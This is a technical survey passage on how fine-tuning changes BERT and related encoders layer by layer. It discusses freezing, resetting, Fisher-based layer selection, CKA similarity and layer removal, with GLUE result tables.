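A similarity score does not show whether a change helps the model do its task. To test this, Merchant and colleagues froze the embeddings and bottom layers during fine-tuning and trained only the layers above them. A frozen layer keeps a similarity of exactly 1 to its pre-trained state, so the small changes that RSA detects in the lower layers cannot occur.

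On MNLI, accuracy did not drop significantly unless they froze the last two layers. On SQuAD, the score dropped significantly when three or fewer layers could change. Parsing accuracy dropped sooner than either. (The plot for this experiment counts layers from 0. If the similarity plot does too, the layer numbers given above for SQuAD and parsing should each be one higher.)

The order of the tasks matches the RSA results, and the freezing experiment avoids RSA's problem with accumulated changes. For MNLI, it shows that fine-tuning the first ten layers is largely unnecessary. The layers themselves may still be needed, because they process every input and pass their results upwards even when frozen. The next section covers other freezing studies, which test more tasks.

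The parsing result surprised Merchant and colleagues because earlier probes had recovered a great deal of grammar from pre-trained BERT, so a parser might be expected to need less retraining than a question-answering system. They suggest that parsing a full sentence takes additional layers because the tree is hierarchical, but they leave the conflict for future work. Whatever the explanation, information that a probe can recover with good accuracy may still need substantial reworking before the model can use it for a closely related task.

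They also tried truncation, discarding all layers above a chosen one and fine-tuning the rest, as Sun and colleagues did on IMDb. They did this partly to separate the effect of freezing from any useful features the pre-trained upper layers might already hold.

The paper describes the result inconsistently, in both the April 2020 preprint and the version published that November. The text says performance is comparable to the full model's at only three layers for MNLI and five for SQuAD, but the plot's caption says both tasks approach full performance by layer 6. The caption is more plausible, because the six-layer BERT-base described in the previous section scored about four points below the full model on MNLI, and a three-layer model is unlikely to do better. Even at six layers, performance is comparable only if a gap of that size is acceptable.

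Together, the two experiments show that adaptation to MNLI doesn't have a fixed location in BERT. The last two layers can adapt the model when the first ten are frozen, and the first six can do most of the adaptation when the top half of the network is removed. Where the adaptation happens depends partly on which layers training can change, and ordinary fine-tuning may change the top layers most only because they are closest to the error signal.

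### Task information moving up, linguistic information fading

If fine-tuning rewrites the upper layers, it might bring information the task needs up from lower layers, erase linguistic information the task doesn't need, or both. Researchers have looked for these effects by training probes on the model before and after fine-tuning.

Merchant and colleagues used eight probing tasks. Each probe was a small network that received a learned mixture of all the layers. The table gives F1 scores for pre-trained BERT, and the other columns give the differences from those scores. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the probe finds, on a scale from 0 to 100.

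| Property to predict | Pre-trained BERT | Embeddings alone | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −9.0 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −12.9 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Grammatical link between two words | 95.5 | −15.6 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Type of named entity | 96.2 | −6.6 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 92.9 | −13.6 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
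| Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 95.7 | −5.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Properties of a participant in an event | 84.6 | −6.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Relation between two entities | 79.5 | −20.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Most of the losses are small. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed changes a score by about 0.7 points, so for MNLI only the change in the phrase-type score is clearly larger than the noise. Fine-tuning on parsing improved the phrase-type score and slightly reduced several of the more semantic ones. A further test measured how much data and how complex a probe is needed to extract each property, and found that fine-tuning made little difference on most tasks.

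Because these probes could draw on every layer, they show only that the information survives somewhere in the model. If a property disappeared from layer 12, the probe could still find it in layer 6. Merchant and colleagues therefore also probed individual layers, testing whether a sentence's grammatical tree could be recovered from the distances between its word vectors. After training on MNLI or SQuAD, the scores fell slightly at the last layer and hardly changed elsewhere. The preprint also reports larger losses on stricter measures, such as whether the probe correctly identifies the main word of the sentence. After training on parsing, scores rose from layer 5 upwards, which means the information needed for the task became easier to extract there.

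*How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) probed each layer for linguistic knowledge and found larger losses. BERT fully preserved this knowledge up to layer 9, after which it declined by an amount that varied by task. The sentiment model was one of two with a significant drop. RoBERTa and XLNet began to lose linguistic knowledge as early as layer 5, and the worst drops exceeded 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, so the difference between them must come from how they were trained, and a layer pattern found in one may not hold for the other.

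The MNLI results are hard to reconcile, though they could both be correct. Of the three tasks that Merchant and colleagues compared, MNLI changed BERT the least, with high similarity between the original and fine-tuned models up to layer 11. In the layer-by-layer probes of 2021, MNLI instead had an unusually large effect, and linguistic knowledge began to decline between layers 5 and 7. A probe may depend on a small part of each vector that contributes little to the overall similarity between tokens, so it can lose accuracy while the RSA score stays high.

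Two other comparisons help show whether fine-tuning replaces linguistic information with task information. *A Pairwise Probe for Understanding BERT Fine-Tuning on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) reports almost identical results for the first five layers of the pre-trained and fine-tuned models on every probing task. Above layer 5, the fine-tuned model did increasingly better on skills specific to reading comprehension, while its scores on synonyms and abbreviations stayed close to those of pre-trained BERT at every layer. Task information therefore increased in the upper layers without an obvious loss of basic word knowledge. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) compares BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, and finds that XLNet changed most and lost the most linguistic knowledge in its final layers. The size of the change was proportional to how much fine-tuning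 improved performance on the task. This is consistent with task information replacing linguistic information, but a correlation across a few models is weak evidence.

### Information that is lost and information that is re-encoded

A drop in probe accuracy after fine-tuning can mean that the hidden states have lost information or that they encode it differently. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) distinguished between the two in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*. They trained probes on pre-trained BERT-base to identify, from a word's hidden state, which of 34 semantic classes the word belonged to in a particular sentence. For example, "Apple" is an organisation in "Apple stock rises" and a food in "Apple juice is healthy". They then fine-tuned the model on four tasks, applied the old probes to the fine-tuned hidden states, and trained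 new probes on those states.

The largest contrast came from part-of-speech tagging. At layer 12, the old probe scored an F1 of 0.835 before fine-tuning (here on a scale from 0 to 1) and 0.072 on the fine-tuned model. A new probe trained on the fine-tuned model scored 0.735. Most of the old probe's drop therefore came from a change in how the model encoded information about meaning, and only about 0.10 reflected information that a probe of that kind could no longer recover.

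This result also helps explain why studies disagree about how much fine-tuning changes BERT. If fine-tuning only rotated the vectors at a layer, a probe trained before fine-tuning could fail completely, a probe trained afterward would do as well as the old one did before, and the RSA score would be exactly 1. Each result would be correct, because the methods measure different things. Zhou and Srikumar (2022) also concluded in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* that fine-tuning largely preserves the original spatial structure of the data points, which is what RSA is designed to detect.

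Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 0.10 was lost because tagging causes BERT to carry grammatical information from lower layers up to the top. The vectors have a fixed size, so this information would displace some information about meaning. However, the probes measured only semantic classes, so the claim that grammatical information moves up is an inference.

Fine-tuning for sentence classification had much less effect. With new probes, the sentiment model scored very slightly below pre-trained BERT, and a model trained to recognise paraphrases scored slightly above it. The old probes also lost less accuracy on these two models than on the taggers. The likely reason, given by Zhao and colleagues, is that the classifiers use only [CLS], whereas taggers use every word. The probed sentences came from Wikipedia, which may have reduced the differences further, given Merchant and colleagues'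 findings on unfamiliar text. A sentiment classifier's decision depends on its [CLS] vector, but neither study shows much about how fine-tuning changes that vector on film reviews.

### The final layer in sentence encoders

*Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (Mohr, Dujany and colleagues, 2026) compares sentence encoders before and after fine-tuning. These encoders are networks similar to BERT that have already been trained further to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. The paper examines how well they match a term to its definition, or a phrase to a paraphrase. The encoder converts a query and all the candidate answers into vectors, and the candidates are then ranked by their cosine similarity to the query.

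Mohr and colleagues tested layers 5 to 12 separately on 4,000 pairs of noun phrases. Their score, the mean reciprocal rank, averages 1 divided by the position of the correct answer, so a correct answer in second place counts 0.5. Layer 12 scored far above layers 5 to 7 even before fine-tuning for this purpose. They then trained the encoder on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms, terms and definitions, and the gap widened, partly because the earlier layers' scores fell. The result held across all the sentence encoders they tested.

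The sharper concentration in the final layer came with better performance on the task that the training data resembled, but worse performance on noun-phrase paraphrases. The correct definition appeared among the first ten results for 65.4% of terms, up from 55.2%. The equivalent figure for noun-phrase paraphrases fell from 70.4% to 65.6%.

Combining layers brought no consistent benefit. Before fine-tuning, using a weighted average of the last four layers instead of layer 12 reduced the success rate on definitions from 55.2% to 39.2%. After fine-tuning, a weighted average scored 65.1%, compared with 65.4% for layer 12 alone. A version that chose different weights for each input scored 65.9%. Mohr and colleagues trained each version only once and warn that differences below one point may not be stable.

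The training method makes some concentration likely. The standard version of the encoder takes its output from layer 12, so training optimises that layer directly for retrieval. Each lower layer also had a learning rate 10% below that of the layer above it, so layer 5's rate was a little under half of layer 12's.

Retrieval also differs from classification because cosine similarity applies a fixed rule to all the numbers in a vector, while a classification head learns which numbers to use. If the vectors at layer 8 all point in roughly the same direction, a ranking by cosine similarity will be poor, but a trained head might still separate the classes well. Mohr and colleagues found that the vectors point in much less similar directions at the final layer. Part of that layer's advantage may therefore come from how its vectors are arranged, rather than from any extra information in them. They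 add that the result may not apply to a model that has had only ordinary pre-training, which is where most BERT classifiers start.

### Layers that change little

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows which layers changed, but a layer that changed little may still be needed for classification. In the invented four-layer classifier, fine-tuning changed only layer 4, even though the label depended on layers 1 and 2.

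Zhao and colleagues found that the top two layers of pre-trained BERT added very little to the semantic-class scores, and they suggest that those layers specialise in predicting masked words. Classification doesn't require that specialisation, so fine-tuning the real model may likewise change the top layers a great deal partly because it replaces what the new task doesn't need. The size of the change doesn't measure how much of it helps predict the label.

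Kovaleva and colleagues also fine-tuned a BERT whose parameters started from random values. It reached 80.5% accuracy on SST-2 and 61.0% on MNLI, compared with 92% and 78.6% for the pre-trained version. Pre-training thus added 11.5 points on SST-2 and 17.6 on MNLI. Because the attention of most pre-trained layers changes only slightly, much of this gain may depend on what fine-tuning leaves in place. The experiment cannot show how much each layer contributed, however, because the random start removed pre-training from all twelve at once.

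## Training with some layers frozen or reset

Kovaleva and colleagues removed pre-training from all twelve layers at once. Other researchers have either frozen chosen layers, as Merchant and colleagues did, or reset them, replacing their pre-trained parameters with random values before fine-tuning and then letting training change them. Freezing tests whether a layer has to change for the model to learn the task, and resetting tests whether its pre-trained values are a useful starting point. In both cases the layer still processes every input, so neither experiment tests whether the finished classifier could work without it.

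### How many top layers need training

Lee, Tang and Lin (2019), in *What Would Elsa Do?*, froze the embeddings and lower layers of BERT and RoBERTa and fine-tuned the rest. They used the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of each model on tasks from GLUE, a standard set of English-language tests. They started with the lower half frozen and froze one more layer at a time, until they were training only the classification head and the small pooling layer below it. The table shows their BERT-base results, averaged over five runs.

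| Task | What the model judges | All layers trained | Top three trained | No layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 58.3 | 47.5 | 29.4 |
| SST-2 | sentiment | 92.7 | 90.8 | 84.9 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences are paraphrases | 90.3 | 85.4 | 81.5 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are in meaning | 88.8 | 88.0 | 78.1 |
| QQP | whether two questions mean the same | 87.9 | 85.3 | 72.0 |
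| MNLI | entailment, contradiction or neither | 84.2 | 82.0 | 56.4 |
| QNLI | whether a passage answers a question | 91.4 | 89.5 | 74.5 |
| RTE | whether one text entails another | 67.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 |

MRPC and QQP scores are F1. CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations with the correct answers, multiplied by 100, so guessing would score about 0. The other scores are accuracies.

Lee and colleagues looked for the smallest number of trainable layers that kept at least 90% of the full model's score. With CoLA excluded as an outlier, the number was three of 12 layers for BERT-base, five for RoBERTa-base, six of 24 for BERT-large and seven for RoBERTa-large. Every model came close to its fully fine-tuned score when half of its layers were trainable. The MNLI result agrees with that of Merchant and colleagues, whose model's accuracy held up until they also froze the last two layers.

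The standard of 90% of the full model's score is too lenient for some tasks. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that always answering "paraphrase" on MRPC scores about 81. BERT-base with no layers trained scores 81.5, just over 90% of the full model's 90.3, so it meets the standard while scoring barely above that baseline. Training three layers achieves less than half of full fine-tuning's gain over the baseline on MRPC and a little under two-thirds on RTE, where the baseline is about 53%, compared with about 96% on MNLI. CoLA, MRPC and RTE therefore all need more than three trained layers to come close to the full model's result. Each has fewer than 9,000 training examples, but dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because STS-B also has fewer than 9,000 and loses almost nothing.

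Both 24-layer models improved slightly on SST-2 with 12 to 16 layers frozen, and Lee and colleagues suspect that these models have more parameters than the task needs. The scores may somewhat understate how well frozen models can perform, because Lee and colleagues reused learning rates tuned for full fine-tuning.

Freezing the lower half of the layers is still common. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) does this for all twelve of its BERT-type and RoBERTa classifiers, so it offers no comparison with full fine-tuning. *Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models for Multi-Label Structural Heart Disease Screening* (2026) makes that comparison on a 12-layer encoder for heart recordings. It uses AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it, where 0.5 is chance. Training the top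 layer gave 0.840, and training the top five gave 0.850, the same as training all twelve.

### Layers that must adapt and layers that must be present

When the embeddings and layers 1 to 9 are frozen, the hidden states after layer 9 are the same as in pre-trained BERT. With three trainable layers above them, the model reaches 82.0% on MNLI. The pre-trained features in the lower nine layers are therefore good enough for this task, at least when the top three layers can be trained.

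The lower nine layers may still contribute to the decision. A freezing experiment tests only whether a layer must adapt, meaning that the model can't learn the task while that layer's parameters stay fixed. It doesn't test whether the layer must be present, meaning that the finished model fails without its computation. In the invented four-layer classifier, layers 1 and 2 had to be present but did not have to adapt.

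Lee and colleagues also always left the top layers trainable, so their results don't show that the top is the best place to train. In *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) compared several places using LoRA, which freezes the original parameter matrices and trains a small correction to each. Applying LoRA to only the middle six of RoBERTa-base's twelve layers gave an average GLUE score 1.1 points higher than applying it to the last six, and 2.3 points higher than applying it to the first six. The top layers may change most in ordinary fine-tuning, but a model can learn at least as well when training is confined to the middle layers as when it is confined to the top.

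The outputs of frozen layers above the middle can still change during training. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) points out that a frozen unit can receive different inputs once training changes the parameters that feed it. With only layers 4 to 9 trainable, for example, layers 10 to 12 apply their old parameters to new hidden states. The outputs of frozen layers stay the same only when everything below them is frozen too, as in the experiments of Lee and colleagues.

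Lower layers have to adapt for some kinds of training. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes encoders that switch temporarily from predicting masked words to predicting the next word. This detour produced an F1 score of 61.6% on later tasks. Freezing layers 1 to 8 during the detour reduced the score to 59.3%, which was not significantly different from skipping the detour. Freezing layers 9 to 15 instead gave 61.2%. Copying the adapted low layers into a model trained without the detour made that model worse, probably because its upper layers had developed alongside different lower ones. This shows that a layer's usefulness can depend on the layers it trained with. The experiments involved further pre-training rather than fine-tuning for classification, so the results don't contradict Lee and colleagues.

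### Resetting layers of BERT-base

*Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* tests BERT on three tasks, SST-2, QNLI and CoLA, with training sets of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 examples (CoLA has no 50,000-example set). The main experiment keeps the pre-trained values in the embeddings and layers 1 to k, resets all higher layers to random values, and then trains the whole model. Repeating this for every k from 0 to 12 shows how much each additional pre-trained layer helps. Unlike truncation, this method keeps the network the same size.

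How much a layer's pre-trained values helped depended heavily on the amount of training data. With large training sets, the early layers accounted for most of the gain, perhaps because the model had enough examples to learn substitutes for the middle and upper layers' values. The early layers' values helped much less when training sets were small, although SST-2 with 500 examples did not fit this trend. With so little data, the model may have had to rely on what the middle and upper layers could already do.

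When data was plentiful, probe accuracy predicted these benefits poorly, since the early layers helped most even though probes on them scored near chance. With 500 examples, the curves for probe accuracy and benefit were much more alike. One explanation offered in the paper is that a small dataset allows only a few useful updates before the model overfits, so fine-tuning stays close to probing, which leaves the encoder unchanged.

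A further experiment with 5,000 examples reset three neighbouring layers at a time and kept the other nine, or kept three and reset nine. On QNLI, almost all the benefit of pre-training came from the first four layers. On SST-2, resetting middle layers did the most damage, while on CoLA the damage was spread more evenly. Resetting a single layer had little effect on any task, except for layer 1 on CoLA.

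If resetting a layer does not reduce the model's final accuracy, training can make up for the lost values. The model might relearn the layer's old computation, learn it in a neighbouring layer, or classify without it. For example, if someone reset layer 2 of the invented classifier and trained it on enough examples to relearn the multiplication, accuracy would recover completely, but the classifier would still need layer 2. Residual connections make it easier for the model to bypass an unhelpful layer, but BERT's layer normalisation prevents a complete bypass.

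To test whether pre-trained parameters are just a better starting point than random ones, the researchers shuffled BERT's twelve pre-trained layers into random orders before fine-tuning. On average, the shuffled models did little better than a model with random layers. Shuffling didn't change the parameters within each layer, so most of the benefit of pre-training must come from how the layers work together in their original order. Shuffles that did well on one of the three tasks also tended to do well on the others, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.83, but the researchers tested only ten shuffles.

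### Resetting the top layers when data is scarce

Zhang and colleagues found that discarding some pre-trained values can improve a classifier. They reset BERT-large's pooling layer and the top one to six of its 24 layers before fine-tuning, choosing the number of layers for each task by validation score. The table gives averages over 20 runs with 1,000 training examples per task. Three passes over that much data give only 96 updates, so Zhang and colleagues also trained for longer, choosing among lengths from 200 to 3,200 updates.

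| Task, 1,000 examples | Standard, three passes | Top reset, three passes | Standard, longer | Top reset, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 52.2 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| MRPC | 80.5 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| QNLI | 78.6 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| QQP | 74.0 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| SST-2 | 89.7 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 91.2 |
| CoLA | 45.9 | 47.6 | 48.8 | 48.4 |

Resetting helped on every task after three passes, and on MNLI it also cut the standard deviation between runs from 4.2 points to 0.6. A known fault in BERT's usual optimiser had caused many runs on small datasets to fail, but all of these runs used a corrected version, so the fault doesn't explain the improvement.

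Zhang and colleagues conclude that the top layers are "potentially overspecialized to the pre-training objective". Zhao and colleagues had suggested much the same about the top two layers of BERT-base. Fine-tuning may have to undo some of this specialisation first, so a randomly initialised layer may train faster. Consistent with this explanation, the top layers ended up closer to their starting values when they were reset before fine-tuning than they did in standard fine-tuning.

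Longer training removed most of the advantage, though. On MNLI the gap shrank from 14.2 points to 1.3, and on CoLA it disappeared. The pre-trained top layers therefore mainly slow down learning, and more updates can repair most of the harm. Resetting the pooling layer alone also helped somewhat, so the twenty-four layers above the embeddings are not the only source of the problem.

The effect also varies between models. On the full RTE dataset, resetting raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 78.2% to 83.5% and cut the standard deviation from 12.1 points to 1.4. This suggests that much of the gain came from avoiding failed runs. ELECTRA-large's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 86.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between its runs. Pre-training may specialise the top layers more in some models than in others, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

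These results seem to conflict with the BERT-base experiments, in which models with little data depended more on their middle and upper layers, but the two are compatible if the useful processing lies mostly below the very top layers. Zhang and colleagues reset at most a quarter of the network and found that resetting more layers eventually stopped helping and could lower the score. The reset layers also stayed in the model and were trained with the rest, so the improvement is not evidence that a trained classifier would work without its top layers.

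### Choosing layers by Fisher information

The experiments so far chose layers by position. Lodha, Belapurkar and colleagues (2023), in *On Surgical Fine-tuning for Language Encoders*, instead ranked them by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to its parameters. For a parameter θ, it is

F = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ)²

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to label y for input x. The average runs over inputs and over labels drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities. If θ changes by a small amount δ, the predicted distribution shifts by about ½Fδ², as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, give a proof.

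Suppose θ is a number added to the score for "favourable" in a two-class sentiment model, and the model gives this class probability p. For that input, F is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.05 when p is 0.95, because the same change in θ has less effect on a confident prediction. The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so F measures how much a parameter can change the prediction, not whether changing it would improve the prediction.

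Lodha and colleagues used 100 examples per task to compute the Fisher information for every parameter of BERT-base. They scored each layer by the square root of the sum of its squared Fisher values, then fine-tuned only the one to five highest-scoring layers. The ranking hardly changed over ten passes of training, so it can be computed in advance.

| Task | All layers | Five highest-ranked | Highest-ranked alone | Lowest-ranked alone |
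|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 58.2 | 57.1 | 42.2 | 20.8 |
| MRPC | 84.6 | 84.8 | 80.6 | 68.4 |
| MNLI | 82.9 | 81.7 | 77.8 | 73.0 |
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 88.5 |
| QNLI | 90.5 | 89.3 | 85.1 | 89.9 |
| QQP | 90.7 | 90.2 | 88.8 | 90.3 |
| RTE | 62.0 | 56.6 | 55.2 | 58.1 |
| STS-B | 57.4 | 53.9 | 46.4 | 52.5 |

Five layers came within about two points of full fine-tuning on six of these eight tasks. Lodha and colleagues conclude that the information for a task often sits in a few layers and that the Fisher score can find them. The last two columns undermine that conclusion because the lowest-ranked layer did better than the highest-ranked one on four of the eight tasks, and on QNLI and QQP it did slightly better than the top five together. The RTE differences could be noise, since the test has only 277 examples, but QNLI has over 5,000 and QQP over 40,000. The STS-B results are also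 doubtful because full fine-tuning scored 57.4, whereas Lee and colleagues reached 88.8 with a similar model.

The study also doesn't compare its chosen layers with layers picked at random, so the good results for five layers may show only that any five layers are enough. Random comparisons exist for individual parameters. In *Fishers for Free?* (2025), BERT-large averaged 82.4 on GLUE when training could change only the 0.5% of parameters with the highest Fisher scores, and 73.2 when it could change a random 0.5%. *FISH-Tuning* (2025) reports that this advantage shrinks as the trainable share grows. Five layers hold about a third of BERT-base's parameters, so which five are chosen may matter little.

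Ogawa and colleagues tested the Fisher ranking against a different score, based on how much a layer changes the [CLS] vector. They compared the vectors entering and leaving each layer across many inputs, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), and ranked layers by 1 − CKA. They had to leave out layer 1 because the [CLS] embedding is the same for every input, so the similarity is zero whatever the layer does. On DeBERTa-v3-base, a later encoder related to BERT, applying LoRA to the six layers with the highest scores gave a GLUE average of 88.2, almost the same as the 88.5 for all twelve. Six layers chosen by Fisher score gave 80.8. On RoBERTa-base the two rankings gave much closer results, 84.7 and 84.2, and taking the middle six layers was only 0.2 points worse than using CKA.

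The large gap on DeBERTa is surprising, because the two kinds of score can agree closely. Pang and colleagues measured both in four text-generating models, using cosine similarity instead of CKA, and found that layers which changed their input more also had higher Fisher scores, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.91 in absolute value. They also ran the missing comparison with random layers. When they fine-tuned the smallest model on mathematics, training the selected layers gave 52.2% accuracy, training the same number of random layers gave 51.4%, and training all layers gave 51.8%. The choice of layers mattered more on common-sense questions, which were not part of the training. The model with selected layers scored 31.8% on these, and the one with random layers scored 27.1%.

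## Removing layers, or information, from a finished classifier

Researchers test whether a finished classifier needs a layer by removing it, rather than freezing or resetting it, and measuring how much accuracy the classifier loses. If they don't retrain the model afterwards, the result describes the original classifier, although the remaining layers may receive inputs unlike any they received in training. Retraining lets those layers adjust to the change, but they can also learn to do what the removed layer did, so the result describes a different classifier.

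### Two blocks of similar layers

In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, ELECTRA-base and the 24-layer ALBERT-large on twelve tasks, including SST-2, MNLI and Yelp. They did not test BERT itself. Before removing anything, they measured how similar the [CLS] hidden states were at every pair of layers. Their score was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Ogawa and colleagues later used to rank layers. It works as follows:

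1. Run n inputs through the model. Put their [CLS] vectors after one layer into a matrix X, with one row per input, and their vectors after the other layer into a matrix Y.
2. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each is a table with n rows and n columns that holds the dot product of every pair of inputs.
3. Multiply each table on both sides by H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. This has the same effect as subtracting the average vector from every row of X and Y at the start.
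4. Compute

CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) × tr(LHLH))

where tr is the sum of the numbers on a table's diagonal. The result is the cosine similarity of the two centred tables, with each written out as one long list. It runs from 0 to 1, and it stays the same if one layer's vectors are a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other's.

In the invented four-layer classifier, CKA can reveal two blocks of layers. Suppose the inputs are "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", and layers 3 and 4 change the "other" number by the same amount for every input, so that centring removes the change. The hidden states after layers 2, 3 and 4 then have a CKA of 1 with one another. The hidden state after layer 1 has a CKA of only 0.09 with each of them, because layer 2 adds a large label number. Layer 1 therefore forms the first block, and layers 2 to 4 form the second.

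Phang and colleagues found two such blocks in almost all of their fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT models. In ALBERT fine-tuned on RTE, the first block covered roughly the first ten layers and the second the other fourteen. Before fine-tuning, similarity declined only gradually with the distance between layers. After fine-tuning, the early block still resembled the pre-trained model, but the later block did not resemble any of the pre-trained model's layers. The boundary was often sharper in RoBERTa, perhaps because ALBERT's shared parameters make abrupt changes between layers harder.

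The similarity of the later layers under CKA suggests that they contribute little, but doesn't prove it. The score depends mainly on the directions in which inputs differ most, so a layer could make a small correction that changes many labels and still leave CKA high. Like RSA, CKA also ignores rotations, so even a score of 1 doesn't guarantee that the classification head would work on a lower layer's output.

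### Removing the top layers

Phang and colleagues sent the [CLS] hidden state from a lower layer to the original classification head, with no further training. On Yelp, RoBERTa scored 96.1 with all its layers and 95.5 without the top four. That is about 15% more mistakes, but a small loss considering that a third of the layers were removed.

This is stronger evidence than the earlier experiments with heads on lower layers. When Sun and colleagues attached a head to layer 8 of BERT, training adapted the first eight layers to it, and early-exit models train a separate head for each layer. Here, the lower layers were not trained to feed the head directly, and the head was trained only on the output of layer 12. The output of layer 8 must therefore have already contained nearly all the information needed to predict the label, in a form this head could use.

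A new head trained on a layer below the top of the fine-tuned model gave similar results when that layer was one of the later ones. A head trained on the same layer of the pre-trained model did much worse at every depth. So fine-tuning had made important changes below the top of the network, although before-and-after comparisons usually find the largest changes in the last few layers.

ALBERT could lose an even larger share of its layers, but ELECTRA could lose almost none. With its original head, ELECTRA performed extremely poorly after losing nearly any number of top layers. Even with a newly trained head, its accuracy fell quickly once one or two layers were gone. Its CKA scores also showed no clear blocks on most tasks. Phang and colleagues suspect that the cause is ELECTRA's pre-training, in which the model makes a yes-or-no judgement about each token instead of a prediction over the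 whole vocabulary, but they did not test this.

It is unclear where BERT falls between these extremes. In Xin and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa-base levelled off at an earlier layer than BERT, so BERT's top four layers may contribute more than RoBERTa's.

### Skipping and swapping layers

Removing a layer from the middle is a harsher test, because every layer above it then receives an altered input. Phang and colleagues skipped every possible run of consecutive layers in RoBERTa on some of their tasks, again without retraining. Skipping a single layer often made little or no difference. The main exception was layer 1, where skipping badly reduced performance on tasks such as CoLA and STS-B. Skipping more layers did more damage, depending on the task. Performance on MNLI and RTE fell sharply once more than two consecutive middle layers were skipped, while performance on SST-2 stayed high until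 three or four were skipped. Skipping several of the later layers still had very little effect.

A layer may be useful even if removing it doesn't hurt performance. Suppose layer 3 of the invented classifier repeated layer 2's multiplication and also added +4 to the label evidence. Removing either layer would leave +4, and the label would not change. Removing both would leave zero, and the classifier would fail. An experiment that removed one layer at a time would therefore make both look unnecessary. The MNLI results may partly reflect this kind of redundancy, since removing one middle layer often hurts performance only a little, but removing three hurts it a lot. Skipping consecutive layers can't detect a backup in a more distant layer.

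Removing a layer from a finished classifier can make that layer look more important than it is. When layer 1 is removed, for example, layer 2 receives raw embeddings, which it never received in training. Some of the resulting errors may come from layer 2 mishandling this unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of what layer 1 computed.

Swapping two layers gives some idea of how harmful unfamiliar inputs are, because it changes what the layers receive without removing either layer's computation. In *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, Zhao and colleagues swapped layers in a BERT-base model that had 80.1% accuracy after fine-tuning on 39,271 MNLI examples. Swapping neighbouring layers without retraining lowered accuracy by only 2% on average.

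Zhao and colleagues then tested all 66 possible swaps of two layers. Accuracy generally fell further as the distance between the layers increased, but this trend reversed at distances above nine. Accuracy was 70% after swapping layers 1 and 12, compared with 62% after swapping layers 1 and 11. They interpret this as evidence that the first and last layers are remarkably similar, but two swaps are limited evidence for that conclusion.

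In another test, they kept a random selection of layers in place and shuffled the rest, trying 100 arrangements for each number of fixed layers. Median accuracy fell to chance only when three or fewer layers stayed in place. After three more passes over the training data, some models with five or more fixed layers matched or beat the original. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* reports that shuffling all twelve layers before fine-tuning destroyed most of the benefit of pre-training. The two results are compatible because that experiment kept no layers in place and started from a model that had not yet learned the task.

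Residual connections probably explain BERT's tolerance. Zhao and colleagues couldn't train BERT without them, so they tested a small image classifier. Swapping neighbouring layers caused almost no loss when the classifier had residual connections, but reduced its accuracy to chance when it didn't, even with layer normalisation added. If each layer adds a modest update to a running sum, the order of two neighbouring updates often matters little.

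BERT's layers are not interchangeable. Zhao and colleagues built models that each repeated a single fine-tuned layer twelve times. All of them performed at chance until retrained. After three more passes of training, the models made from layers 2 to 5 did best, and those made from higher layers did poorly. The higher layers seem to depend on processing in the layers below them.

### Removing layers and training again

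In *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) removed layers from pre-trained models and then fine-tuned what remained for three passes over the data. Their experiment shows how small a model someone can start from to save memory and time, but it doesn't show which layers a finished classifier uses.

Removing the top layers worked best when four or six had to go. The table gives scores on each task's development set.

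| Task | BERT, all 12 layers | BERT, lowest 8 | BERT, lowest 6 | RoBERTa, all 12 layers | RoBERTa, lowest 8 | RoBERTa, lowest 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 92.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 |
| MNLI | 84.0 | 82.5 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 86.2 | 84.4 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 89.7 | 87.6 | 91.7 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| QQP | 91.1 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| STS-B | 88.8 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 |
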